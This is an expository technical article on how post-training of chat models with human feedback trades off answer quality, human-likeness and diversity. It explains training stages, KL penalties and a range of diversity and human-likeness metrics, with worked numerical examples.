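# Trade-offs among quality, human-likeness and diversity in chat models trained with human feedback

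## How a chat model is trained and why three aims can conflict

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text until it predicts well how a text continues. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This further training, called post-training, turns the network into a useful assistant, but it often makes the assistant's answers more similar to one another, and less like human writing, than the text the network first learned from.

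That side effect matters because people want more than one thing from such a model. A user who asks for the opening of a short story wants a good one (quality). She may also want it to read as though a person wrote it (human-likeness), and if she asks ten times, she probably wants ten different openings (diversity).

### Answers as draws from a distribution

Given any text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In a process called sampling, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a probability distribution over complete texts. The user sees one sampled answer and cannot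 tell from it, however good it is, whether the next would be different.

A setting called temperature changes how often less likely tokens are drawn. Suppose that after "The old woman opened the" a model gives "door" a probability of 50%, "letter" 30% and "cage" 20%. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, "door" rises to about 66% and "cage" falls to 11%; at a temperature of 2, "door" falls to 42% and "cage" rises to 26%. At temperatures close to zero, the software almost always draws "door". Temperature never changes which token ranks first, but high settings make both surprising choices and mistakes more likely.

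Training changes a model's output distribution, so developers need to measure how far apart two distributions are. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose a forecaster predicts what a source will produce next, using odds from somewhere else. The KL divergence is the forecaster's average extra surprise, compared with someone who knows the source's true odds. It is zero only when the two sets of odds agree.

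The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which one the samples come from. Suppose human writers set a third of their openings at sea, a third in kitchens and a third in courtrooms, while a model writes only sea openings. If the samples come from the humans, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives kitchens and courtrooms zero probability. If they come from the model, it is modest, since a human might well have written any of the model's openings. Pretraining uses the first version, which heavily penalizes omissions. The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during preference tuning, described below, uses the second, which penalizes them much less.

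### What a base model does with the request

Pretraining shows the network text and adjusts the network to give more probability to each token that comes next. Chaudhari and colleagues show that this is the same as minimising the KL divergence with samples drawn from the training text, so the network is penalised for every kind of writing in that text to which it gives too little probability. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens to pretrain a family of models whose data and code the Allen Institute for AI has published in full.

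The result is a base model, which is poor at conversation. As Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a base model "does not answer you. It continues you." Asked for the capital of France, it may add a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions often appear in lists. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) had a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

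A base model may not answer a request for a story either. Given "Write the opening of a short story", it might produce another writing exercise or a teacher's marking scheme. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compares base and tuned models on fiction, reports that base models often produce repetitive text or something that is not a story, so its experiments supply the first words of a real one. The openings then vary widely. One might begin in the middle of a quarrel, another with a weather report, and a third might break off into a forum signature. They can sound human, since people write all of these things, but they are less like human writing than they first appear. In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues gave the same story beginnings to successive versions of one Olmo model and judged the base version "not simply human-like" because its emotion was excessive and its style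 inconsistent.

Recent base models also learn from more than human text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's "midtraining", a stage of 100 billion tokens that comes before post-training. Comparing such a base model with its tuned version may therefore understate the effect of training on instructions.

### From base model to assistant

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the need for post-training to a mismatch between two goals, capturing the statistics of text and serving a user. For many requests, such as one for a gripping first sentence, nobody can write the user's goal as a formula. Developers instead either show the model good answers to copy or collect judgements and try to infer what the judges wanted.

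Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to copy good answers. It uses the same training rule as pretraining, but the data are requests paired with good answers. Developers usually score the model only on the answer tokens, so that it learns to respond to users rather than imitate them. After SFT, a model asked for a story opening writes one. Verma points out that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best match that demonstrator, which is often another model. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from older systems in their data with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which plausibly narrows the range of voices even before preference training begins.

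Preference tuning starts with a judge comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. In the classic recipe, developers use many such choices to train a reward model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model altered to output a single number. Once trained, it can score answers that no judge has read.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that number to train the chat model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of the high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with new answers. Because a reward model only approximates what people like, a chat model trained too hard to raise its score will produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the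 score, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the SFT model that RLHF started from. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. This is the lenient kind of KL divergence, because the samples come from the model being trained. The penalty is large for writing openings that the reference model would almost never write, and much smaller for dropping the kitchen and courtroom openings.

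Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while again keeping the model close to the reference model. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem as RLHF with fewer components. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas in RLHF the model writes new ones throughout training.

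Training with human feedback does not always use human judges. Many of the preference pairs for Olmo 3's chat version were labelled without one. For some pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took one answer from a large model and one from a tiny model and labelled the large model's answer as preferred. For others, they had a GPT model do the judging. Human taste still influences the chat model this way, but indirectly.

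The newest standard training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's output, for example by running tests on code or checking the answer to a sum against the known one. Verma argues for RLVR on the grounds that flattery can't raise a program's score as it can a reward model's, though the program may still be checking the wrong thing. No program can determine whether a story opening is good, though one can check that it has fewer than a hundred words. Even training on mathematics problems can change the stories, because the same network writes them.

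The balance between the training stages has shifted over the years. In the table, the sizes for InstructGPT (OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT) and Tülu 3 come from Lambert, and those for Olmo 3 come from Ettinger and colleagues.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 10,000 examples, mostly by people | 33,000 prompts with compared answers | 31,000 prompts, scored by a reward model |
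| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million examples, mostly by other models | about 1 million pairs | about 10,000 prompts, scored by a program |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2.15 million prompts | 260,000 prompts | a mixture of chat, mathematics and code |

Recent models still follow this order. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, pretrained an open model on 7.1 trillion tokens, then applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They finished with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which became popular in 2026. In this step, one model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that several specialist models assign to them. Lambert counts nine specialists used to train Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, and more than ten for some other models.

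Post-training has often used little computation compared with pretraining. Lambert estimates that it took about 5% of the total for DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, though the share has been growing in newer models. He explains the large effect of so little training as elicitation, meaning that the base model already has the abilities and post-training brings them out. If so, some of the variety that seems to vanish might still be in the network and could be recovered with the right prompt. Lambert doubts that this theory fits the most compute-intensive recent post-training recipes.

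After this training, a chat model's writing is fluent but oddly familiar. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models for a story, with no further guidance. One story begins "The lighthouse at the edge of the world did not guide ships" and introduces a keeper named Elias. The opening is good, but about half of the 20,000 stories they collected contain a lighthouse.

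### Where the aims collide

Quality is a property of a single answer, while diversity is a property of the whole distribution of answers. A judge compares two openings, or a reward model scores one, without reference to the others the chat model might have written, so neither can mark down a lighthouse opening for being the ninth that day. The score doesn't reward diversity. A chat model that always repeated the best-scoring opening would lose no reward, and only the KL penalty would discourage the repetition.

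Quality conflicts with diversity because making good answers more probable makes others less probable, including openings that were merely unusual or that a minority of readers would have liked best. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base version of one small Llama model had about three times the diversity of its tuned version and about a sixth of the quality.

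Quality and human-likeness conflict because people often write badly. They ramble, misspell words, get facts wrong and answer questions with "dunno". A model that matched human text perfectly would do all of this as often as people do, and few people would choose it as an assistant. Training that removes these faults also removes some of what makes text look human-written. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model that came closest overall to the stylistic range of human English was a base model.

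The conflict between human-likeness and diversity is less obvious, because human writers as a group are varied and a model that matched the whole group would be too. The two aims conflict when human-likeness means that each answer, taken alone, could pass for a person's. A model can meet that standard by using one convincing voice every time. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, see something like this in the strongest models, whose stories approximate individual human stories but don't differ from one another as human stories do. Training a model directly to sound human carries the same risk. *HAL* (2026), which tested such training, reports that several conversational traits varied less afterwards. The aims can also conflict in the opposite direction, when a model is more varied than people are. The base model that Li and colleagues studied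 varied far more in style than the human authors did.

None of these conflicts arises for every request. A question about the capital of France has only one right answer, so a different answer would be wrong. Li and colleagues make a similar point about summaries, where users want consistency. The conflicts arise when a request has many good answers, as with stories, advice, names for a dog or opinions on a contested question. Even then, a fall in variety can be partly a gain. When D K and Hatzel followed one model through its post-training, they left out the base version because it did not produce coherent stories. A simple count of how often outputs differ would count that incoherence as variety.

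## Defining and measuring the three objectives

Whether a trade-off appears can depend on the choice of measure. For the same set of stories, counting different words may suggest that post-training made a model's writing more varied, while comparing their content suggests it became less varied. "Human-like" is a vaguer term than "varied", and whether a response counts as "good" depends on who judges it and what instructions they are given.

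### Helpfulness

In chat, quality mainly means helpfulness. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described the assistant that Anthropic wanted to build as helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as it can. It also asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting a better approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language (which spells out a processor's instructions one by one). An honest assistant gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless assistant avoids giving offence and declines to help with dangerous acts.

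Askell and colleagues called these criteria subtle and ambiguous, and expected good behaviour to be a compromise among them. The criteria do not include diversity or human-likeness. The honesty criterion also limits human-likeness, because the assistant has to be truthful about its own abilities and not merely imitate what a humble expert would say.

In practice, raters decide what counts as helpful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the "more helpful and honest" of two responses. The company told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them follow their own intuitions. OpenAI gave its raters more direction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes about 40 contractors who passed a screening test,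 received detailed instructions for each task and ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. They had to infer what the user wanted and skip requests that were too unclear.

The criteria sometimes conflict, for example when a user asks for something harmful. OpenAI put helpfulness first when it collected training data for InstructGPT, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

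Researchers usually summarise such judgements as a win rate, the share of prompts for which raters prefer one model's answer to another's. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3, the base model it started from, in 85% of direct comparisons. Raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and noted specific faults, such as invented facts. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the winner of roughly a quarter of comparisons depended on who was judging. Some of that disagreement is carelessness and some is presumably taste, and a reward model trained on the pooled choices cannot separate the two. The InstructGPT paper also notes that the raters had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted.

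Researchers often replace the human raters with a language model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, had GPT-4 compare each answer with a reference answer, after checking that its choices were a good proxy for human choices. If a task has a checkable answer, researchers can measure accuracy instead. For such tasks, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report whether Olmo 3 is correct when it always picks the most likely token, whether the most common of 16 sampled answers is correct, and whether at least one of the 16 is correct.

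Pass@16, the share of problems that a model answers correctly at least once in 16 attempts, rewards variety as well as quality, because a model that repeats one wrong answer 16 times gets no credit. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right in 56% of single attempts, and a version trained to reason before answering was right in 93%. But both had a pass@16 of at least 94%.

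### Four senses of human-likeness

Google's stated goal for Meena, a chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation, was human-likeness. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) measured it with two questions. Crowdworkers judged whether a reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. As a reply to "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, while "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

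The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) includes specificity because a chatbot can score well on sensibleness alone by giving evasive replies. Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot of the time. They found none of GenericBot's replies specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

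People scored 86% on SSA, and the full version of Meena scored 79%. SSA is the average of sensibleness and specificity, and 97% of what people said made sense, so their specificity must have been about 75%. People sometimes give vague replies such as "That's nice". A chatbot that was always sensible and specific would score higher than people but be less human-like, so SSA mixes quality with human-likeness. This did little harm in 2020. When Adiwardana and colleagues asked workers directly whether replies looked human-like, the answers tracked SSA closely across systems. But every chatbot in that comparison scored below people, so higher quality also meant being more human-like. Above the human score, a chatbot can improve in quality without becoming more human-like.

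Researchers now use "human-like" in at least four senses, and a model can do well in one while doing badly in another.

| Sense | What a tester compares | A model that succeeds here and fails elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The model's texts as a body with people's texts: words, lengths, topics, mistakes | It writes form letters and legal notices as often as people do, so it often sounds impersonal |
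| Behaviour | The probability the model gives each option with the choices people make | It predicts choices well but answers only "A" or "B" |
| Indistinguishability in conversation | A judge's guess about who is talking with the truth | It plays the same convincing person in every conversation |
| Tone | The model's manner with that of a person talking: warmth, informality, "I" | It opens every answer, even a legal notice, with a friendly aside |

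The behavioural sense of human-likeness has the least to do with writing style. Suppose 100 people choose between £40 for certain and a coin toss for £100, and 60 of them take the certain money. A model that gives the certain money a probability of 60% predicts the group's choices as well as possible without knowing anything else about its members. If the model always takes the certain money instead, it makes the typical choice but gives zero probability to the choice 40 people made.

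Conversational tests can reward vagueness. Adiwardana and colleagues note that entrants in Turing test contests, where judges try to tell programs from people, often try to avoid detection by being strategically vague. Meena's judges knew in advance that they would be talking to a chatbot, so there was no advantage in hiding that fact.

Perplexity is the standard measure of human-likeness in the textual sense. It measures how well a model predicts text written by people. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had ten equally likely candidates, so lower is better. Across versions of Meena, lower perplexity went with higher SSA. However, changing how answers are sampled from a single model can change human-likeness in one sense without a matching change in the other. The clearest demonstration comes from a measure built to combine the senses.

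### What a perfect match with human text implies

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) starts from an imaginary game. A coin toss decides whether a sentence comes from the model or from people, and an ideal guesser, who knows how likely each is to write every possible sentence, guesses which it was. The model's score is twice the guesser's error rate. The score is 1 if the model and people have identical distributions over sentences, because the guesser is then wrong half the time, and 0 if they have no sentence in common, because the guesser is then never wrong.

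The guesser does best by naming whichever source is more likely to write the sentence. In the earlier example, the model writes only sea openings, all as good as the human ones, while people divide theirs equally among sea, kitchens and courtrooms. The guesser answers "model" for every sea opening and "people" for the rest. It errs only when the coin picks a person and that person writes about the sea, which happens one time in six, so the score is a third. The model looks perfect to a human judge who reads one opening at a time and doesn't know that it writes only about the sea.

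The guesser can also identify a model by its bad writing, which people rarely produce. A model that scored 1 would write every sentence exactly as often as people do, so it would match them in both quality and diversity.

By the same argument, a model whose answers are better than the human average cannot match people exactly. Suppose half of people's answers to some question are good and half are bad, and a tuned model gives good answers 70% of the time, with the same variety as people within each group. The guesser guesses "model" for good answers and "people" for bad ones, and is wrong 40% of the time, which gives a score of 0.8.

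Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the score equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the two distributions' average quality can differ by at most that distance. A model whose average quality is 0.2 higher than people's can therefore score at most 0.8, whatever the training method.

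Human-likeness can be reconciled with quality by choosing a reference other than the average writer. Hashimoto and colleagues allow the reference to be a distribution given by experts, in which case matching it requires high quality. The model would also need to match the experts' variety, and its developers would need enough expert writing to measure that variety.

The ideal guesser needs only a sentence's probability under the model and its probability among people. The model supplies the first. The second is unknown in practice, so HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) estimates it by asking 20 crowdworkers how typical the sentence looks. On Reddit comments, their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred. A simple classifier then guesses whether a person or the model wrote each sentence, based on the 16 sentences closest to it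 on these two measures, and HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. Running the classifier on the human ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. If adding the model's probabilities makes the classifier more accurate, the model's output lacks variety, so the diversity score is HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

Hashimoto and colleagues applied this to a model that writes headlines. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised HUSE-Q from 0.58 to 0.92, so human raters could barely tell a single headline from a journalist's. But HUSE-D fell from 0.95 to 0.34 and the overall score from 0.53 to 0.26, so the model's headlines as a whole had become less human-like. The model gave an extremely low probability to some headlines that people write, such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office", which raters found as typical as the model's own clumsier version. The probability was low partly because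 "front office" is an unusual name for a team's president and general manager.

The HUSE experiments used single sentences from the small models of 2019, and the method needs a model's probabilities as well as its text. A low score shows that the model's text differs from human text, but a high score may only mean that the classifier missed differences a better one would find. HUSE-Q also depends on how typical raters find a text rather than how helpful it is, so a model that consistently answered better than people, in ways that raters found untypical, would lose points.

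### Diversity across prompts and within one

Early work on diversity in neural chatbots addressed their tendency to give the same reply to different questions. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on film subtitles and asked it what it was doing, what its name was and how old it was. Its top answer each time was "I don't know". That phrase occurs in 0.45% of the lines in the training data, which is a high rate for a single phrase. It can also follow almost any question, so a system that picks the most likely reply will often pick it.

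Their remedy was to choose the reply T to a message S that maximises

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T | S) is the probability of the reply after that message, p(T) is its probability in general, and λ sets how heavily the rule penalises generic replies. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 4% after "What is your name?" and 2% in general, while "My name is John" has 1% and 0.01%. With λ at 1, the rule compares the ratios, which are 2 and 100, and selects "My name is John". Li, Galley and colleagues applied the rule only when choosing replies and left the training unchanged. In one version they had to restrict the penalty to the first few words, because penalising common phrases also penalised fluent ones and made the output ungrammatical.

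They measured the effect with distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2, which instead divides the number of different pairs of adjacent words by that total. On Twitter conversations, their best variant raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. The quality score, which measured similarity to real replies, also rose. Quality and diversity did not conflict here because the dull replies were also poor ones.

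But this is not the diversity that a user wants who asks for ten story openings. Li, Galley and colleagues explicitly aimed at one non-trivial reply, and a chatbot that said "My name is John" every time would have satisfied them. Kirk and colleagues make the distinction exact. They draw K = 16 answers to each of N = 500 prompts and apply any diversity measure D in two ways:

per-input diversity = average over the N prompts of D(the K answers to that prompt)

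cross-input diversity = D(one answer from each of the N prompts)

A model that memorised one excellent story for each prompt would score well on cross-input diversity but have no per-input diversity. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this objection to distinct-n, which researchers usually computed across prompts. Measuring cross-input diversity would reveal the opposite failure, in which a model writes in the same manner for every prompt, such as by putting a lighthouse into stories regardless of the request.

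### Words, meanings and contradictions

Distinct-n penalises long answers. The longer a text runs, the more often it has to reuse words, so the ratio of different words to all words falls even if the writer's vocabulary stays the same. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this by dividing by the number of different tokens that a random draw of the same length would contain. The result is expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD:

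EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

N is the number of different tokens, C the total number of tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary has 1,000 words, a random draw of 100 words contains about 95 different ones, and a draw of 1,000 contains about 632. A short set of answers with 60 different words in 100 has a distinct-1 score of 0.60, while a long set with 400 in 1,000 scores 0.40. EAD instead divides the 60 by 95 and the 400 by 632, which gives both sets a score of 0.63.

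Liu, Sabour and colleagues compared the corrected scores with crowdworkers' ratings of the diversity of ten dialogue systems. The correction raised the rank correlation with these ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. The formula assumes that all tokens are equally likely, which isn't true in any language, and on Twitter text EAD still fell as length grew. Kirk and colleagues average EAD over sequences of one to five tokens so that the score also reflects repeated phrases.

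EAD counts the same story told twice in different words as variety. Researchers compare meanings with Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. SBERT diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers.

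The two measures can move in opposite directions, so reporting only one can be misleading. When Karouzos and colleagues compared base Olmo 3 with its finished reasoning version on story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while SBERT diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the trained model uses varied vocabulary to express the same content. Part of the rise in EAD may be due to the base model getting stuck in loops, since repetitive text contains few different words even when the stories differ.

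Embeddings can miss differences of opinion. "Rent control lowers rents" and "Rent control raises rents" share a topic and almost every word, so their embeddings are likely to be close. A natural language inference (NLI) model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. NLI diversity goes up with each contradiction between answers and down with each implication. It comes closer than the other automatic measures to capturing variety of viewpoint, but incoherent answers also raise the score. On contested topics, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 still contradicted itself from one answer to the next, even as its answers became more similar by the SBERT measure. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the contradictions reflected a range of positions or incoherence.

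Researchers disagree about how far to trust these measures. Kirk and colleagues chose EAD, SBERT and NLI because they read a 2021 study by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant as showing that all three align well with human judgements of diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study as finding that neural measures did worse than people at judging diversity of content in human writing. It adds that developers typically train networks like SBERT on human text, so it is unclear how well these networks handle the odder output of a language model.

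### The effective number of answers

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) borrows a measure from ecology that is easier to interpret than an SBERT diversity of 0.20. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species, which is ten if ten species are equally common and close to one if nearly every animal belongs to the same species.

To compute the Vendi score of n answers, one first fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of that table, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of species in a habitat. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

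Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For n answers, it runs from 1, when all are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy and benchmark of diversity measures, groups it with measures that mostly estimate an effective number of distinct elements.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five copies of a lighthouse story and five of an unrelated courtroom story. Two eigenvalues are then ½ and the rest are zero, so the entropy is log 2 and the Vendi score is 2. The score would still be 2 with 500 copies of each. If nine answers are the lighthouse story and one is the courtroom story, the score drops to about 1.4, since a user will rarely see the second story. If there are five copies of each but the two stories have a similarity of 0.5, the score is about 1.75.

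If answers fall into equal-sized clusters, each unrelated to the others, the Vendi score doubles when the number of clusters doubles. The average dissimilarity between answers rises by less each time, from 0.5 with two clusters to 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight.

The Vendi Score depends on the similarity measure used. SBERT does not reliably distinguish opposed opinions, so a score based on SBERT similarities does not either. The score also does not measure quality, so ten unrelated pieces of gibberish would score close to 10. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing it with a separate quality measure.

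### Counting only the usable answers

That defect matters most in a comparison with a base model, whose failures are often unlike one another. Shypula and colleagues propose counting an answer only if it is acceptable and differs in meaning from the others:

effective semantic diversity = number of different meanings among the valid answers / number of answers drawn

They tested the idea mainly on computer programs, because a computer can check both conditions. Each of their 108 tasks describes the input a program will receive and leaves open what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same output for every test input.

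Suppose a base model and its tuned version each produce ten answers. The base model's answers are all different, but only two are valid. The tuned model gives nine valid answers, which have four different meanings.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers out of 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Different answers, valid or not | 10 | 5 |
| Different meanings among valid answers | 2 | 4 |
| Plain distinctness | 1.0 | 0.5 |
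| Effective semantic diversity | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Plain distinctness halves from the base model to the tuned one, but effective semantic diversity doubles, because the user gets four distinct valid answers instead of two. The tuned model still repeats itself more, since its nine valid answers contain only four distinct ideas, while the base model's two valid answers differ from each other. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in practice, with preference-tuned models producing more usable variety overall but less variety among their valid programs.

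The fraction of distinct answers depends on how many answers are sampled. If the tuned model can give only four distinct answers, the fraction is at most 0.4 for ten samples and 0.04 for a hundred, so a comparison is fair only when both models produce the same number of answers. To compare groups of unequal size, Shypula and colleagues use the share of all pairs of answers that count as different. As the sample grows, this share settles at a fixed value instead of shrinking towards zero.

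For programs, however, the pairwise version treats two invalid answers as the same, and likewise two valid answers with the same meaning, but it treats a valid and an invalid answer as different. In the example, the base model scores 17 pairs out of 45, or 0.38, and 16 of those 17 pair a working program with a broken one. This rule can lower a model's score when its programs improve. A model that gives five identical valid programs and five broken ones scores 25 out of 45, or 0.56. If the broken ones are repaired so that all ten are valid and identical, the score falls to zero, although the user has one usable idea in both cases. Comparing only valid programs removes this problem but leads to unequal group sizes.

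For stories, where no program can check validity, Shypula and colleagues have a language model rate the quality of each answer and the similarity of each pair on scales from 0 to 1. The distance between two answers is then

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

A pair that contains a worthless answer now scores close to zero, as it should. But better quality alone can raise the score. If the quality of every answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while their similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score roughly doubles, from 0.125 to 0.243, even though the answers are more alike.

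For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separate variety among correct answers from variety caused by different mistakes. They compute SBERT diversity once over all 16 answers to a prompt and once over only the correct ones. The difference between the two figures is the variety due to mistakes, and a fall in the second figure means the correct answers have become less varied. The method needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, and it can't be used for tasks such as writing a story opening, which have no definition of "correct".

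## Choosing a training objective: imitation, reward and the KL penalty

Every training objective has a target distribution, the distribution over answers that a model would reach if training worked perfectly. A model can therefore lose variety because the target is narrow or because training fails to reach a broad one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* for treating these as separate problems. Much of the later disagreement about diversity collapse is about which one causes it.

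### Imitation

Pretraining and SFT both minimise forward KL, the form of KL divergence estimated on samples from the training text. Both aim to match the distribution of that text, so a model that imitated human writing perfectly would be as varied as human writers and as prone to mistakes. Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the faults that language models learn from their training data.

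SFT raises quality by changing what the model copies, and its target is only as broad as the example answers.

Few networks match their target exactly, and for those that fall short the direction of the divergence matters. Reverse KL takes its samples from the model instead. Suppose people write sea openings 49% of the time, courtroom openings 49% of the time and a garbled mixture of the two 2% of the time, and a very small network can learn only one of two approximations:

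| | Sea | Courtroom | Garbled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Broad model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad model, even though a third of its openings are garbled, while reverse KL is lower for the narrow one, which hardly ever writes about a courtroom. Lambert uses the usual labels, "mode covering" for forward KL and "mode seeking" for reverse KL, where a mode is a region of high probability. The labels describe how a model falls short of the target, and a network flexible enough to match the target would learn the same distribution under either divergence.

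### Reward alone

If developers drop imitation and only maximise average reward, the optimal model puts all its probability on the best answer, because any probability on the second-best answer lowers the average. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that a better reward model would not prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible answer, the optimal model would still give only one answer.

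In RLVR, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0, so many answers tie for the top score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model repeating a single correct answer then earns exactly as much as a model that gives all of them. The objective therefore doesn't determine which of these models training produces, and the result depends on accidents of training.

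Korbak and colleagues argue that the spread of a model's outputs is useful even in translation or summarization, where one could argue that the user only wants the best output. The spread shows how uncertain the model is, which matters when mistakes are serious. They add that the single most likely output is often poor, and that methods that draw on the whole distribution can improve on it.

### The target that a KL penalty sets

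RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = average of r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and r(y) is the reward. The average runs over the trained model's own answers, and so does the penalty, which makes it a reverse KL. Written as a sum over answers, the objective is

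J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Dymetman gives a short route to the optimum. Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to one. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

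Substituting this back gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the target distribution, and maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to π*.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model gives each response y a prior probability, and exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood, giving more weight to responses with higher reward. On this reading, the reference model supplies fluency and variety, and the reward supplies quality by reweighting text the reference model can already write. They conclude that this is why RLHF keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. They concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β, but their conclusion depends heavily on β.

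### Three answers and one small difference

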